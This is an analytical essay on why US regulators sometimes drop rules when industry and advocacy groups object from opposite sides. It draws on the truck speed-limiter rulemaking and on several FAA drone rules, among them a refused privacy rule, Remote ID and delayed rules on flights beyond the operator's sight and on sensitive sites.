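# When Opposing Objections Lead Regulators to Do Nothing

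## How objections from both sides can stop a rule

Regulatory inaction is a government agency's failure or refusal to issue a rule that it has the power to issue. It includes long delays, withdrawing a draft, and refusing a request to write a rule. In one common account, companies complain that a planned rule is too strict, advocacy groups complain that it is too weak, and the agency drops it because it can't satisfy either side. Objections that ask for opposite changes to the same proposal are *opposed objections*. They are easy to find in the files of abandoned rules, but it is much harder to show that they caused the abandonment, because agencies have many other reasons not to act.

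In 2006 the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the country's largest group of trucking companies, and Road Safe America, a safety group, each asked the US government to require speed limiters on heavy trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration agreed to start work on a rule (NHTSA, 2011). In September 2016 it published a draft with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies. The draft would have required limiters on new trucks and buses above 26,000 pounds. The agencies had not yet chosen the top speed and asked for views on 60, 65 and 68 miles per hour.

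Both sides objected to the draft. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, argued that trucks moving slower than the cars around them would cause more crashes. Steve Owings of Road Safe America called it "outrageous" that the draft covered only new trucks (YubaNet, 2016). Other safety groups wanted a 60 mph limit on every truck, according to FleetOwner's *Speed limiters* (2016). Even the ATA refused to back the draft as published, though it still wanted some kind of rule, as Overdrive's *ATA calls speed limiter mandate proposal flawed* (2016) reported. FMCSA announced a second attempt in 2022, but in July 2025 FMCSA and NHTSA withdrew both the draft and the later plan in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025).

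### How a US rule is made

A federal agency can write binding rules only where Congress has given it the power. Sometimes Congress orders a rule and sets a deadline. More often, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency chooses its own subjects, prompted by accidents, new data, lawsuits or the President. Anyone may also file a *petition for rulemaking*, a formal request that the agency write, change or repeal a rule, and the agency must answer it. Granting a petition commits the agency only to begin the rulemaking process. NHTSA did not grant the truck petitions until January 2011, and it took more than five years after that to publish a draft rule.

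Before publication, a "significant" draft rule (one that has large economic effects or raises important policy issues) goes to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA examines the estimated costs and benefits and checks that the rule fits the President's policy preferences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Independent commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission, were exempt from this review for decades. A 2025 executive order ended the exemption, and in 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss Federal Trade Commission members at will. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, welcomed the ruling in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) as confirmation that presidents may oversee these commissions'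 rules. The ruling also means that a reluctant White House can now hold up nearly any federal rule.

The agency then publishes the *proposed rule* and invites comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. Officials must base their decision on the whole record, including the comments, scientific data and expert opinion, and may not decide by counting comments. When they publish the *final rule*, they must respond to the major criticisms and explain why they rejected the alternatives. This is hardest when objections conflict, because the agency must then answer each side. If the comments raise difficult questions, the agency may also revise the draft and ask for comments again, or end the rulemaking.

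OIRA reviews rules again in their final form. They normally take effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for major rules, and Congress can overturn them through a fast-track procedure. Opponents can then sue, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step.

In the European Union, the counterpart of a major US rule is often a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls for evidence and assesses the likely effects before it drafts anything, according to its *Planning and proposing law*. It takes public feedback again once the proposal is out. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must then adopt the text, so a proposal can fail if they cannot agree or if the Commission abandons it. In California, a state agency must take comments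 for at least 45 days and finish within one year of its notice, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* US federal agencies have no general deadline of that kind.

### Why no rule can be the cheapest choice

The claim that opposed objections lead to inaction rests on three premises, and they are not equally well supported.

The argument's first premise, and the easiest to accept, is that at least one side will attack any rule. Sant'Ambrogio's *Agency Delays* (2011), a study of why agencies stall and what courts might do about it, describes how a well-organised industry that opposes a rule can sue, or lobby Congress to cut the agency's budget or change its mandate. After federal officials proposed in 1969 to require passive restraints in cars, manufacturers fought them in court and in Congress, and eventually won an amendment to the governing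 law that favoured recalls of defective cars over standards that forced new technology. Advocacy groups have less money, but they too can attack a rule once it is published.

The law fairly clearly supports the next premise, that inaction is harder to challenge in court than action. Shapiro (2019), in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, compared three ways in which an administration can deregulate. If it repeals a rule, judges look closely at whether the evidence behind the old rule supports the repeal. They are less strict if it modifies the rule, and they defer almost completely if it never writes one. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that nobody can sue over a failure to act unless the law required the agency to take that particular step. Otherwise, challengers can petition the agency and sue if it refuses, but the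 Supreme Court has described judicial review of a refusal as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". Part of the difficulty is that the judge sees only a petition and a letter rejecting it, and little in either can contradict an agency that cites other priorities. If the agency never answers, the court applies a loose test of whether the delay is reasonable.

This protection shrinks as a rulemaking advances. Shapiro points out that judges look more closely when an agency ends a rulemaking after gathering a full record, because they can then test its reasons against the evidence. The truck agencies withdrew their rulemaking with more than 22,000 comments on file, so they were more exposed to judicial scrutiny than if they had refused the petitions at the start.

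The last premise is that officials take more blame for what they do than for what they leave undone, and act accordingly, which is usually called *blame avoidance*. People can trace a bad rule to the officials who issued it, whereas the harm from a missing rule is spread over many people, few of whom know that a rule was possible. This premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the other two. Sant'Ambrogio mentions "fear of the political costs of a decision" as one reason why agencies stall, but only in passing and among many others. He also gives a counterexample in which inaction drew blame once something went visibly wrong. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, many people blamed the federal agency in charge of offshore drilling for failing to issue adequate safety rules, and the criticism forced an overhaul of the agency.

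A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows how the premises combine. The numbers represent trouble of every kind, including lawsuits, hostile hearings and bad press.

| The agency's choice | Trouble from industry | Trouble from advocates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Weak rule | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| No rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An agency that wants only to minimise complaints issues no rule, even though each camp would complain less about the rule it favoured than about no rule. If only industry's complaints counted, they would total 1 under the weak rule and 2 under no rule, so the agency would write the weak rule. If only the advocates' complaints counted, it would write the strict one. In this example, the agency issues no rule only when both camps' complaints count. A rule halfway between the two would not help much, because each camp's complaints would come to 3.5,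 for a total of 7. The agency would prefer a compromise to no rule only if it brought the total below 4.

The result also changes easily. If the officials believe in the rule enough to accept more than 3 extra points of trouble, they issue it. They also issue a rule if Congress has set a deadline that a court is ready to enforce, and this adds 4 points of trouble to doing nothing. The total for doing nothing is then 8, which is more than for either rule. The model therefore predicts inaction only where officials are lukewarm about the rule and nobody can punish delay, so opposition from both sides is not a complete explanation.

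### Permissive and prohibitive fallbacks

The bottom row of the table leaves out the *fallback*, which is what the law allows or forbids without a new rule. Under a *permissive fallback*, the activity may continue, so delay favours those who carry it out. Under a *prohibitive fallback*, the law bars the activity, so delay hurts those who want to start.

Two of Sant'Ambrogio's examples fit these types. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is slow to set a standard for a workplace hazard, workers go without the protection that Congress intended, and employers get what he calls a windfall by putting off the cost of complying. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is slow to approve a new drug, the company cannot sell it while its patents run down, and patients who need the drug go without it. In 1962, by contrast, Congress told the FDA to review whether 16,573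 drugs already on sale worked, and let manufacturers keep selling them until the agency decided. Nearly half a century later, the FDA had still not finished.

If the fallback in the invented example is permissive, the bottom row becomes 0 from industry and 4 from advocates. The total is still 4, and the agency still does nothing. But industry now prefers no rule (0) to the weak rule (1), so it has a motive to attack even a mild rule it could easily tolerate. Under a prohibitive fallback, the numbers swap. Opponents of the activity then gain from waiting, and they have reason to find fault with any rule that would allow it, however strict.

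Because officials must answer serious criticism, even a mistaken objection can prolong the process, and a camp may object merely for that reason. According to Sant'Ambrogio, a company can let officials know that it will fight, so that they turn to less contentious subjects. It can also respond slowly to requests for data, or keep adding favorable studies to the record and threaten to sue if the agency closes it too soon.

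Stalling objections are hard to tell from honest ones. In the truck case, FleetOwner reported that both the ATA, which had petitioned for the rule, and the independent drivers, its chief opponents, asked for more time to comment. The ATA had good reasons. Safety technology had advanced in the ten years since its petition, states had changed their speed limits, and the draft lacked the requirement for existing trucks that safety groups also wanted. But a group that wanted to stall could have sent much the same letter. Better evidence is whether the objector later proposes a text it would accept, and whether it still accepts that text once the agency adopts it.

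Industries can also be divided. Schneider National, a large carrier that had petitioned alongside Road Safe America, had capped its own trucks at 65 mph since 1996. A general rule would have cost it little and slowed its smaller rivals, and one independent driver accused the large companies of wanting to "hamstring their competitors". When large firms already comply with a proposed rule, not adopting it favours the small ones.

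### Rival explanations

Regulators may have abandoned a rule for some other reason, even if both sides objected to it. Five other explanations come up often.

The agency may lack *legal authority*. Opponents of the truck rule argued that it would bring back, for trucks, the national speed limit that Congress repealed in 1995. The agencies conceded only that the proposal could be seen as inconsistent with the statute, which was one of several doubts they listed. Agencies can also use such a claim as an excuse. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency denied a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly on the ground that it had no power to do so. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected that reading of the law and told the agency to reconsider.

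The agency may instead have too few staff for the work Congress gives it. OSHA delayed a rule on hexavalent chromium, a toxic metal compound, in part because the Clinton administration wanted its ergonomics standards done first. Congress sometimes causes the shortage by passing a law without funding the work it requires. One way to check for a shortage is to see whether the agency was finishing other rules of similar size at the time.

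*Thin evidence* was the main reason the agencies gave in the truck case. They had estimated that a limit of 65 mph would save between 63 and 214 lives a year by making crashes less severe, but they had never been able to estimate how many crashes speed limiters would prevent or cause, and the comments did not provide the missing evidence. Evidence can also be thin because someone prevented it from being gathered. Sant'Ambrogio recounts how private meetings with industry halted a study of ethylene oxide, an industrial chemical, and how the lack of that study was later used to justify inaction.

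That case overlaps with the next rival explanation, *industry influence*. Agencies depend on companies for information and have reason to stay on good terms with them, while the people a rule would protect are usually scattered and poorly organised. On this account, one camp has quietly won and there is no stalemate. If the fallback is permissive, both explanations predict no rule, and the file alone may not show which is right. If the fallback is prohibitive, officials under the industry's influence would hurry to lift the ban, while officials afraid of both camps would leave it in place.

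Finally, the *government may not want the rule*. Shapiro treats this kind of inaction as a deliberate strategy. Under President Reagan, OSHA issued no new health standards for five years. In 2017, after President Trump ordered agencies to drop two rules for each new one, they took 67 deregulatory actions and three regulatory ones. The ratio in his second term is ten for one. Claims Journal's *Safety Advocates Think Truck Speed Limiter Rule Could Stall* (2016) reported advocates' fear that the truck rule would not survive the change of president. The 2025 notice withdrawing the rule cites the new administration's deregulation orders.

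Neither a change of president nor quarrels over the 2016 text can explain the ten years between the truck petitions and the draft. Those years spanned one Republican and one Democratic president, and the text did not yet exist. The Truck Safety Coalition said in 2022 that the rule had been delayed more than 20 times in a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *Truck Safety Agency Seeks Speed Limiters Despite Driver Wariness*. Something other than the 2016 comments held the rule up at first, though those comments may have helped to stop it later.

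### Is it wrong to wait?

Some delay is sensible. In "The Law of 'Not Now'" (2014), Harvard law professors Cass Sunstein, who had recently run OIRA, and Adrian Vermeule defend an agency's freedom to put off decisions. No agency can do everything its statutes permit, they argue, so putting some things off is an ordinary part of the job. They also argue, as The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies' Decisions "Not to Decide?"* explains, that officials deciding whether to act now may consider things the law would forbid them to consider when writing the rule itself, such as the President's wishes, the interests of other agencies or a bill pending in Congress.

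Sunstein and Vermeule set three limits on agency inaction. An agency must normally obey a clear deadline in a statute. It may not refuse to decide a matter Congress told it to decide merely because it dislikes Congress's policy. Even where the statute says only that it "may" regulate, it cannot keep putting other matters first until the law has no effect. On this view, an agency could lawfully wait for a dispute between two camps to cool, but not indefinitely.

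Sant'Ambrogio had made the opposing case three years earlier. He sees an agency as the agent of the members of Congress who passed its governing statute, and delay as a way for the agency, or others with influence over it, to escape their instructions. A President, an industry or a committee chairman who lacks the votes to repeal a statute can get much the same result by slowing the rules that carry it out. Sant'Ambrogio accepts delay when the extra time improves the decision, judged by the statute's aims, enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. He would let agencies largely set their own priorities, but would require them to justify their pace once substantive work on a rule has begun.

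Shapiro replies to Sunstein and Vermeule that courts have given agencies' priorities too much weight. He argues that a statute telling an agency to protect people is not neutral between protecting them and doing nothing, so judges should demand fuller explanations for inaction, even though priorities are hard to judge from outside. The disagreement is about whether political discomfort is a legitimate reason to wait. Sunstein and Vermeule let agencies consider it when deciding when to act. Sant'Ambrogio accepts it only if waiting also advances the purpose of the law, which waiting to avoid a dispute with both sides rarely does.

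### Three questions for each case

*Were the objections opposed?* The camps must have wanted to move the same proposal in opposite directions. In the truck case they did in 2016, and the few commenters who named a speed split almost evenly among the three options. By 2022, more than 15,000 comments opposed continuing and about 300 offered some support. Agencies may not decide by counting comments, but that is far from an even split.

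The truck agencies gave eight reasons for their decision, from missing data to the powers of the states, but did not include disagreement among commenters. Other regulators have come closer to citing it. The U.S. Department of Education (2024) withdrew a proposed rule on when schools could keep transgender students off teams matching their gender identity. It had received more than 150,000 comments. Some commenters asked for a rule that let more of these students play, and others asked the Department to drop the rule entirely. The Department cited the comments and pending lawsuits, and decided not to regulate "at this time". On the same day, it ended talks on how colleges bill students for textbooks, referring to "this mix of input" and calling for more research. Both decisions came a month before a new president took office, which could also explain them.

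The fallback, meaning what applies when no rule is issued, usually shows who gained from having no rule. It does not prove motive, since a party can profit from a delay that it did nothing to cause. Independent truckers could keep driving faster, which protected their income because slower trucks cover fewer miles and make fewer deliveries. Large carriers could go on limiting their own trucks but lost the chance to see their rivals limited too. If the agencies' estimate of lives saved was sound, other people on the road lost their lives as a result. In the school case, the Department went on applying its general athletics standards from the 1970s and left the disputed question to the courts, so the fallback was neither a ban nor a complete absence of rules.

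## Drones, a refused privacy rule and a delayed flight rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flight in the United States, has faced objections from several sides over its drone rules since 2012. It refused to write a privacy rule, finished a rule on identifying drones in flight about a year after proposing it, and missed the deadlines Congress set for two others. Because the agency and many of the commenters were the same throughout, comparing these cases helps separate the effect of conflict from other causes of delay.

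The fallback differed from case to case. Until August 2016, nobody could fly a drone commercially without individual permission from the FAA. The agency gave it to more than 5,500 operators, for work such as photographing houses and inspecting infrastructure, according to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Drone companies pressed for a rule because the fallback left most of them with no lawful business. In February 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to plan within 270 days how to "safely accelerate" the entry of civil drones into the national airspace.

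The FAA had never limited what a pilot could film, so without a privacy rule, anyone who could lawfully fly a drone could record whatever other laws allowed. Delaying the rule did not hurt drone companies, but people who feared surveillance needed it to get any protection from the FAA.

### EPIC's petition and the first lawsuit

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, petitioned for such a rule within weeks of the 2012 law, and more than 100 organisations, experts and advocates joined the petition. Judge Henderson (2016), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. FAA*, dates the petition to February 24, 2012, while EPIC's own account of the case gives March 8. Henderson counts 33 months between the petition and the FAA's reply, which fits the February date better. The difference did not matter in the later lawsuits.

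EPIC argued that drones could follow people cheaply and without their knowledge. It cited cameras that could track 65 targets across 65 square miles, as well as infrared sensors, licence-plate readers and facial recognition. It asked the FAA to write privacy rules for both private and government drones, covering how operators use and keep data, how drone flights affect property rights, and whether a person could get a restraining order against a drone.

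The FAA replied on November 26, 2014, in an ambiguous letter. The agency's regulations let it fold a petition into a rulemaking it has already begun on the same subject. They also let it dismiss a petition that may have merit but raises no immediate safety concern, or that it cannot take up because of other priorities. The FAA wrote that privacy was "not an immediate safety concern", which pointed to a dismissal, and it closed by "dismissing" the petition. But it also promised to consider EPIC's arguments in its coming rule on small drones, which pointed to folding the petition into that rulemaking.

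EPIC waited for the FAA's proposed small-drone rule before suing. When the FAA published it on February 23, 2015, the agency declared privacy issues "beyond the scope" of the rulemaking, and EPIC sued on March 31. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer for the group, told Courthouse News that EPIC sued when it did because the FAA had explicitly excluded privacy.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, dismissed the case on May 10, 2016. Anyone challenging an FAA order has 60 days to do so, and EPIC had sued 125 days after the letter. Henderson agreed that the letter "does lack clarity", but held that EPIC should have treated it as final and sued within the 60 days to be safe. The court had previously excused a late challenge when the FAA had told a company to wait because it was about to replace the disputed order, but EPIC had received no such assurance. The court dismissed EPIC's challenge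 to the proposed rule as premature, since courts review only final decisions.

It was hard to tell when the FAA refused the petition. Even in EPIC's own account, the FAA dismissed it in November 2014, denied it in February 2015 and denied it again in June 2016.

### What the privacy comments asked for

In its explanation of the final small-drone rule, published on June 28, 2016, the FAA (2016) described about 180 comments that raised privacy concerns. Most of the commenters supported bringing drones into the airspace, but they disagreed about whether drones created a new privacy problem and who should deal with it.

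EPIC wanted the FAA to start again with a proposal that included limits on data use, transparency requirements and public accountability. Colorado Ski Country USA and the National Association of State Departments of Agriculture also wanted privacy provisions in the rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, was willing to wait for a later rule. It proposed limiting what data operators could collect, analyse and keep, creating a standard way for them to disclose their practices, and letting people opt areas out of data collection.

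The Illinois Farm Bureau, the Colorado Cattlemen's Association and the International Association of Amusement Parks and Attractions objected to drone flights over private property, and several commenters wanted the FAA to require the owner's permission first. The amusement parks also worried about their intellectual property. The National Farmers Union worried that companies or the government might collect data and use it against a farm's owner.

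Other commenters saw no need for FAA rules. The Professional Photographers of America argued that existing law already covered privacy, and the News Media Coalition thought the states could handle it best. Wisconsin's land surveyors asked for an exemption from any federal limits. The University of North Georgia considered the privacy risk minimal if drones took pictures from at least 300 feet and operators did not use facial recognition.

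Several groups, including the Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services, also doubted that the FAA had the power to act. The Cattlemen and the Farmers Union had raised their own concerns about drones, but they agreed that privacy rules were outside the agency's authority. Groups that worried about drones therefore did not necessarily want the FAA to regulate privacy.

The FAA said the comments showed "a lack of consensus" on the risks, the remedies and its own role. That comes close to citing conflict as a reason for inaction, but these were not quite opposed objections in the strict sense. Because the proposal contained no privacy provisions, nobody could call them too strict, and the dispute was over whether to add them.

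The flight provisions of the same rule did draw opposing objections. The International Center for Law and Economics and TechFreedom jointly argued that limits such as those on night flights and flights over populated areas probably violated the right to free speech. The group Green Vegans warned that the FAA was underestimating the effect of large numbers of drones on wildlife. The FAA answered both objections, loosened the daylight requirement to allow flights at twilight, and issued the rule.

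### A voluntary code and a second lawsuit

The FAA pointed people with privacy concerns to a multistakeholder process, in which companies and advocacy groups try to agree on a voluntary code. President Obama had ordered the talks in February 2015, eight days before the FAA published its proposal. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ran these talks and others on facial recognition.

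The group finished its code in May 2016. Under the code, operators should give people notice of filming where practicable, avoid deliberately collecting data where people can reasonably expect privacy, and keep personal data no longer than they need it. News organisations are exempt. EPIC objected that such a process could not create legal limits on drone surveillance or rights for the people being watched. The FAA published its final rule in June 2016 and promised to keep contributing to the NTIA process, although the group had already finished its code.

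EPIC sued again in August 2016, this time within the deadline and over a final rule. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case on June 19, 2018 because EPIC had not shown *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that the rule caused and a court could remedy. Judge Sentelle (2018), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration*, examined sworn statements from two members of EPIC's advisory board, who feared surveillance by delivery and reconnaissance drones around Boston and in Florida. The rule did not appear to authorise most of those flights, since it excluded air carriers and required the pilot to keep the drone in sight. The remaining fear would come true only if the rule increased drone use in those places and the drones carried cameras, recorded the two members and invaded their privacy.

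EPIC also claimed an injury to its own work, but it filed no sworn evidence of that injury, even though the court had reminded it to do so. Sentelle contrasted EPIC with an animal-rights group that had won standing to challenge the Agriculture Department's failure to issue rules protecting birds. That group had shown that without the rules it could not get inspection reports or file complaints. After two lawsuits, the court had still not decided whether the FAA had to consider privacy.

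Others later cited the refusal as a precedent. An FAA advisory committee on flights beyond the operator's sight considered privacy provisions and rejected them. The News Media Coalition (2022) supported the committee's decision in an August letter to the FAA. It argued that state statutes and court-made law already protected people from unlawful recording in private spaces, whatever device was used, and that the FAA had recognised in 2016 that such questions were outside its scope.

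### Conflict or lack of authority

The timing suggests that the 2015 comments did not cause the refusal, because the FAA had dismissed the petition and put privacy outside the scope of its proposal before it received any of them. The agency already knew the subject was contentious, because in 2013 it had consulted the public about privacy at the drone test sites that Congress had ordered. An expectation of conflict may have influenced its decision, but no statement it made before the comments shows this.

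The FAA's main legal argument was that Congress had made it a safety agency. Pilots had long carried cameras for news, surveying and film-making, and the FAA had never regulated cameras to protect privacy. Congress did not mention privacy in the drone provisions of the 2012 law. The FAA also cited *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency's general duty to serve the public interest does not let it pursue aims unrelated to the purposes of its statutes. In July 2016 Congress had a chance to give the FAA power to regulate privacy. EPIC's list of press coverage includes a Computerworld headline from that month, "FAA compromise bill drops key drone privacy provisions".

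There are reasons to doubt that the FAA lacked the power to make a privacy rule. The reason it gave in 2014 for refusing one was a lack of urgency, not a lack of power. Its general powers include making flight rules for "protecting individuals and property on the ground", and EPIC argued that the FAA had read the word "hazard" in the 2012 law too narrowly. The agency had also required the operators of its test sites to publish privacy policies and obey privacy laws. It said it did this under its power to set contract terms, which is broader than its power to make rules. That distinction is sound in law, but the test-site requirements show that the FAA could do something about privacy when it wanted to.

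Lack of authority explains the refusal better than conflict does. The FAA gave a credible legal reason, and several groups with privacy concerns accepted it. Its reading of the law was stronger than the one the Supreme Court rejected in the greenhouse gas case, because the Clean Air Act defines pollutants broadly enough to cover those gases, whereas Congress wrote nothing about drones and privacy in 2012. But no court ruled on the FAA's reading, so an agency more interested in privacy might have written a rule and successfully defended it in court.

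### Remote identification

The FAA adopted its rule on remote identification, or Remote ID, even though commenters disagreed, so disagreement alone is not enough to stop the agency. Remote ID is a signal that a drone sends in flight to show its identity and location and, in most cases, where its operator is. The FAA compares it to a digital licence plate. The agency published the proposed rule on December 31, 2019, received about 53,000 comments, and published the final rule on January 15, 2021.

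The Helicopter Association International and the League of California Cities expressed general support for Remote ID, and most supporters expected it to improve safety and privacy. Power companies and amusement parks wanted to know who was flying over their sites, and universities wanted help for their campus police. The drone industry also broadly supported Remote ID because it would allow more kinds of flight, according to the law firm Wiley's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule*. The FAA had described identification as critical to allowing flights over people and at night, which the 2016 rule barred without a waiver. Companies thus accepted a new duty because the 2016 rule kept them out of work they wanted.

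EPIC also wanted the rule but thought the proposal was too weak. It had argued since 2015 that drones should broadcast information to the public, and it objected to an option that would have let some drones send their data only to a private company (EPIC, *FAA Announces Final Rule for Remote Drone ID*, 2021).

Hobbyists raised the opposite objection to the Remote ID proposal, that it was far too strict. The First Person View Freedom Coalition, whose members fly drones using a live video feed, warned that it would destroy their hobby, make drone racing illegal and turn hobbyists into criminals. Others argued that model aircraft had caused no deaths, that only law-abiding flyers would comply, and that older aircraft could not carry the extra equipment. Many opposed any regulation of recreational flying.

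The FAA finished the rule by dropping the part that caused the most trouble, a proposed requirement that most drones send their data over the internet to private "service suppliers", which might have charged subscription fees. The agency admitted that it had not foreseen many of the technical problems that commenters raised. The FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021) lists the removal first among the major changes. The FAA also let hobbyists keep using a single registration number for all their aircraft, made more sites available for flying without Remote ID, and allowed owners to attach a broadcasting device to an older drone. It estimated that the rule's net cost over ten years fell by about 60 percent, from $582 million to $227 million.

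Dropping the internet link gave something to each camp, whereas a rule halfway between them might have annoyed both. It made the rule cheaper for hobbyists. It also made the rule stricter in the way EPIC wanted, because drones that would have reported only through the internet now had to broadcast to anyone nearby. A requirement that one camp finds too expensive and the other finds inadequate is a good candidate for removal, and an agency may not discover it until it reads the comments.

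Leaving out an internet-based system hurt companies that had hoped for one. Reichmann (2021) reported in *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules* that Wing, a drone-delivery company that shares a parent with Google, publicly opposed the omission. The FAA cited security, privacy, connectivity and regulatory problems. Supporters of the internet system replied that leaving it out also created privacy problems and held back innovation.

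In *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), hobbyist Tyler Brennan and his company, RaceDayQuads, challenged the FAA's rule in the D.C. Circuit on constitutional and procedural grounds, including a claim that it amounted to an unlawful search of drone pilots. The court upheld the rule on July 29, reasoning that pilots generally cannot expect privacy in the location of a drone they fly in the open.

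The FAA completed its Remote ID rule, which drew about 53,000 comments, after refusing to write a rule on drone privacy, which had drawn about 180. Remote ID had two advantages. In 2016 Congress had told the FAA to develop identification standards with industry and to issue rules or guidance based on them, and in 2018 it confirmed that the agency could apply such rules to hobbyists. A well-funded industry also wanted the rule. Because privacy lacked both advantages, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

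### Flights beyond the operator's sight

The 2016 rule requires a drone's pilot to keep it in view. A company that wants to fly farther needs a waiver or other special permission, and must show that its precautions are sufficient. That makes it hard to run a large delivery service or inspect a long pipeline. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to replace case-by-case approval with a general rule, known as Part 108. The agency had four months to publish a proposal and another 16 months to issue the final rule.

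The FAA missed both deadlines. It published the proposal on August 7, 2025, nearly 11 months after the September 2024 due date. The final rule was then due by December 7, 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on December 8 the rule was still under White House review at OIRA, which had held it since July 10.

The main dispute is over who must give way. Many aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but some small private planes do not. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft not broadcasting its position would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that there are exceptions near airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

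The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wants to keep the existing principle that right of way depends on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it sends a signal. AOPA asked the FAA to publish a revised proposal before finishing the rule. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on these provisions without issuing a revised proposal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

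Drone companies want the rule out as soon as possible. Scott Shtofman of the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the industry's trade group, said on the day of the deadline that operators had "built their plans around it". AUVSI also wants requirements matched to each flight's risk, a way for companies with existing waivers to move to the new system, and the companion rule for firms that supply services to drone operators. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to open up routine work in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics if the FAA gets the safety design right. But industry officials told Aviation Week's *Waypoint* that they see the rule as only a starting point for flying at commercial scale.

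The two groups do want opposite things, and the lack of a new rule affects them differently. Companies must rely on waivers while they wait, and a firm without one can't start. Private pilots keep their present right of way as long as there is no new rule, so another round of comments would do them little harm. That does not show that AOPA was stalling, since it proposed specific terms it could accept, and the risk of collision is a serious objection. Firms that already hold waivers might also gain from delay because it holds back new competitors, although their trade group is asking for speed.

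Conflict explains only part of the delay. The proposal came 11 months late, and public comments can't have caused that because there was no text yet to comment on. The clearest effect of the right-of-way dispute was the reopening of comments in January 2026. The FAA still sent a final rule to the White House almost five months before the deadline, so most of the delay that made it miss that date happened during OIRA's review. Pilots' objections may have continued to matter there, but so may disagreements between departments or the administration's own priorities. When the deadline passed, no default rule took effect, and the waiver system continued.

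### Sensitive sites

The FAA was even slower to protect sensitive places from drones. In July 2016 Congress gave it until January 2017 to set up a process for owners or operators of power plants, refineries, chemical plants, amusement parks and similar sites to request restrictions on nearby drone flights. In 2018 Congress added railway facilities and ordered a proposed rule by March 31, 2019, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure*. Congress added state prisons in 2024. The FAA published a proposal on May 6, 2026, more than seven years after the second deadline.

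The FAA's *Designation Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026) proposes two levels of protection for permanent sites in 16 sectors, including energy, chemicals, dams and healthcare. The owner would have to show that the site needs a restriction, and the FAA would take public comments on each one before approving it. Under a standard restriction, operators working under the FAA's commercial and other established flight rules could still cross the site if they broadcast Remote ID, took the shortest practicable time and notified the facility. A "special" restriction would cover highly sensitive places, mostly federal, and entry would require the consent of both the responsible government agency and the FAA. Neither kind would let an owner jam or shoot down a drone. The FAA estimates that restrictions at more than 9,000 sites would cost $21 million to $31 million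 a year.

The FAA acknowledges that owners and drone companies have opposing interests. It describes closing airspace as a remedy to use only when necessary, and asks commenters which other flights it should allow through and what exclusion would cost commercial operators. It later extended the comment period to August 5, according to AVweb's *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (2026). But the main delay came before the FAA had proposed a rule for either side to oppose.

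During the delay, the existing arrangement favoured drone operators. Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026) reports that a private owner who wanted a flight restriction had to find a government sponsor. The losers included utilities, refineries and chemical companies, which were concentrated and well organised, and Congress had intervened three times on their side. The delay therefore can't be explained simply as industry getting what it wanted, though drone companies had reason to be content with it.

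A staff shortage could explain the delay, but the FAA finished Remote ID during those years, so it had some capacity for large drone rules. It may have preferred to settle identification first, because the proposed restrictions depend on a guard at a refinery, for example, being able to tell a permitted drone from a suspicious one. That could explain a wait until 2021 or, allowing time for drone owners to comply, 2023, but not the years after that. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty*, which the FAA cites as a reason for limiting the restrictions to critical infrastructure. The proposal followed within a year, which suggests that pressure from the White House led the FAA to act after three acts of Congress had failed to.

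## Facial recognition, failed talks and the laws that followed

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), whose talks produced the voluntary drone code, had begun similar talks on facial recognition more than a year earlier. Facial recognition software measures a face, stores the measurements as a *template* and compares them with the templates of known people. The software needs only an ordinary photo or video, so a shop or an app can identify people without their knowledge.

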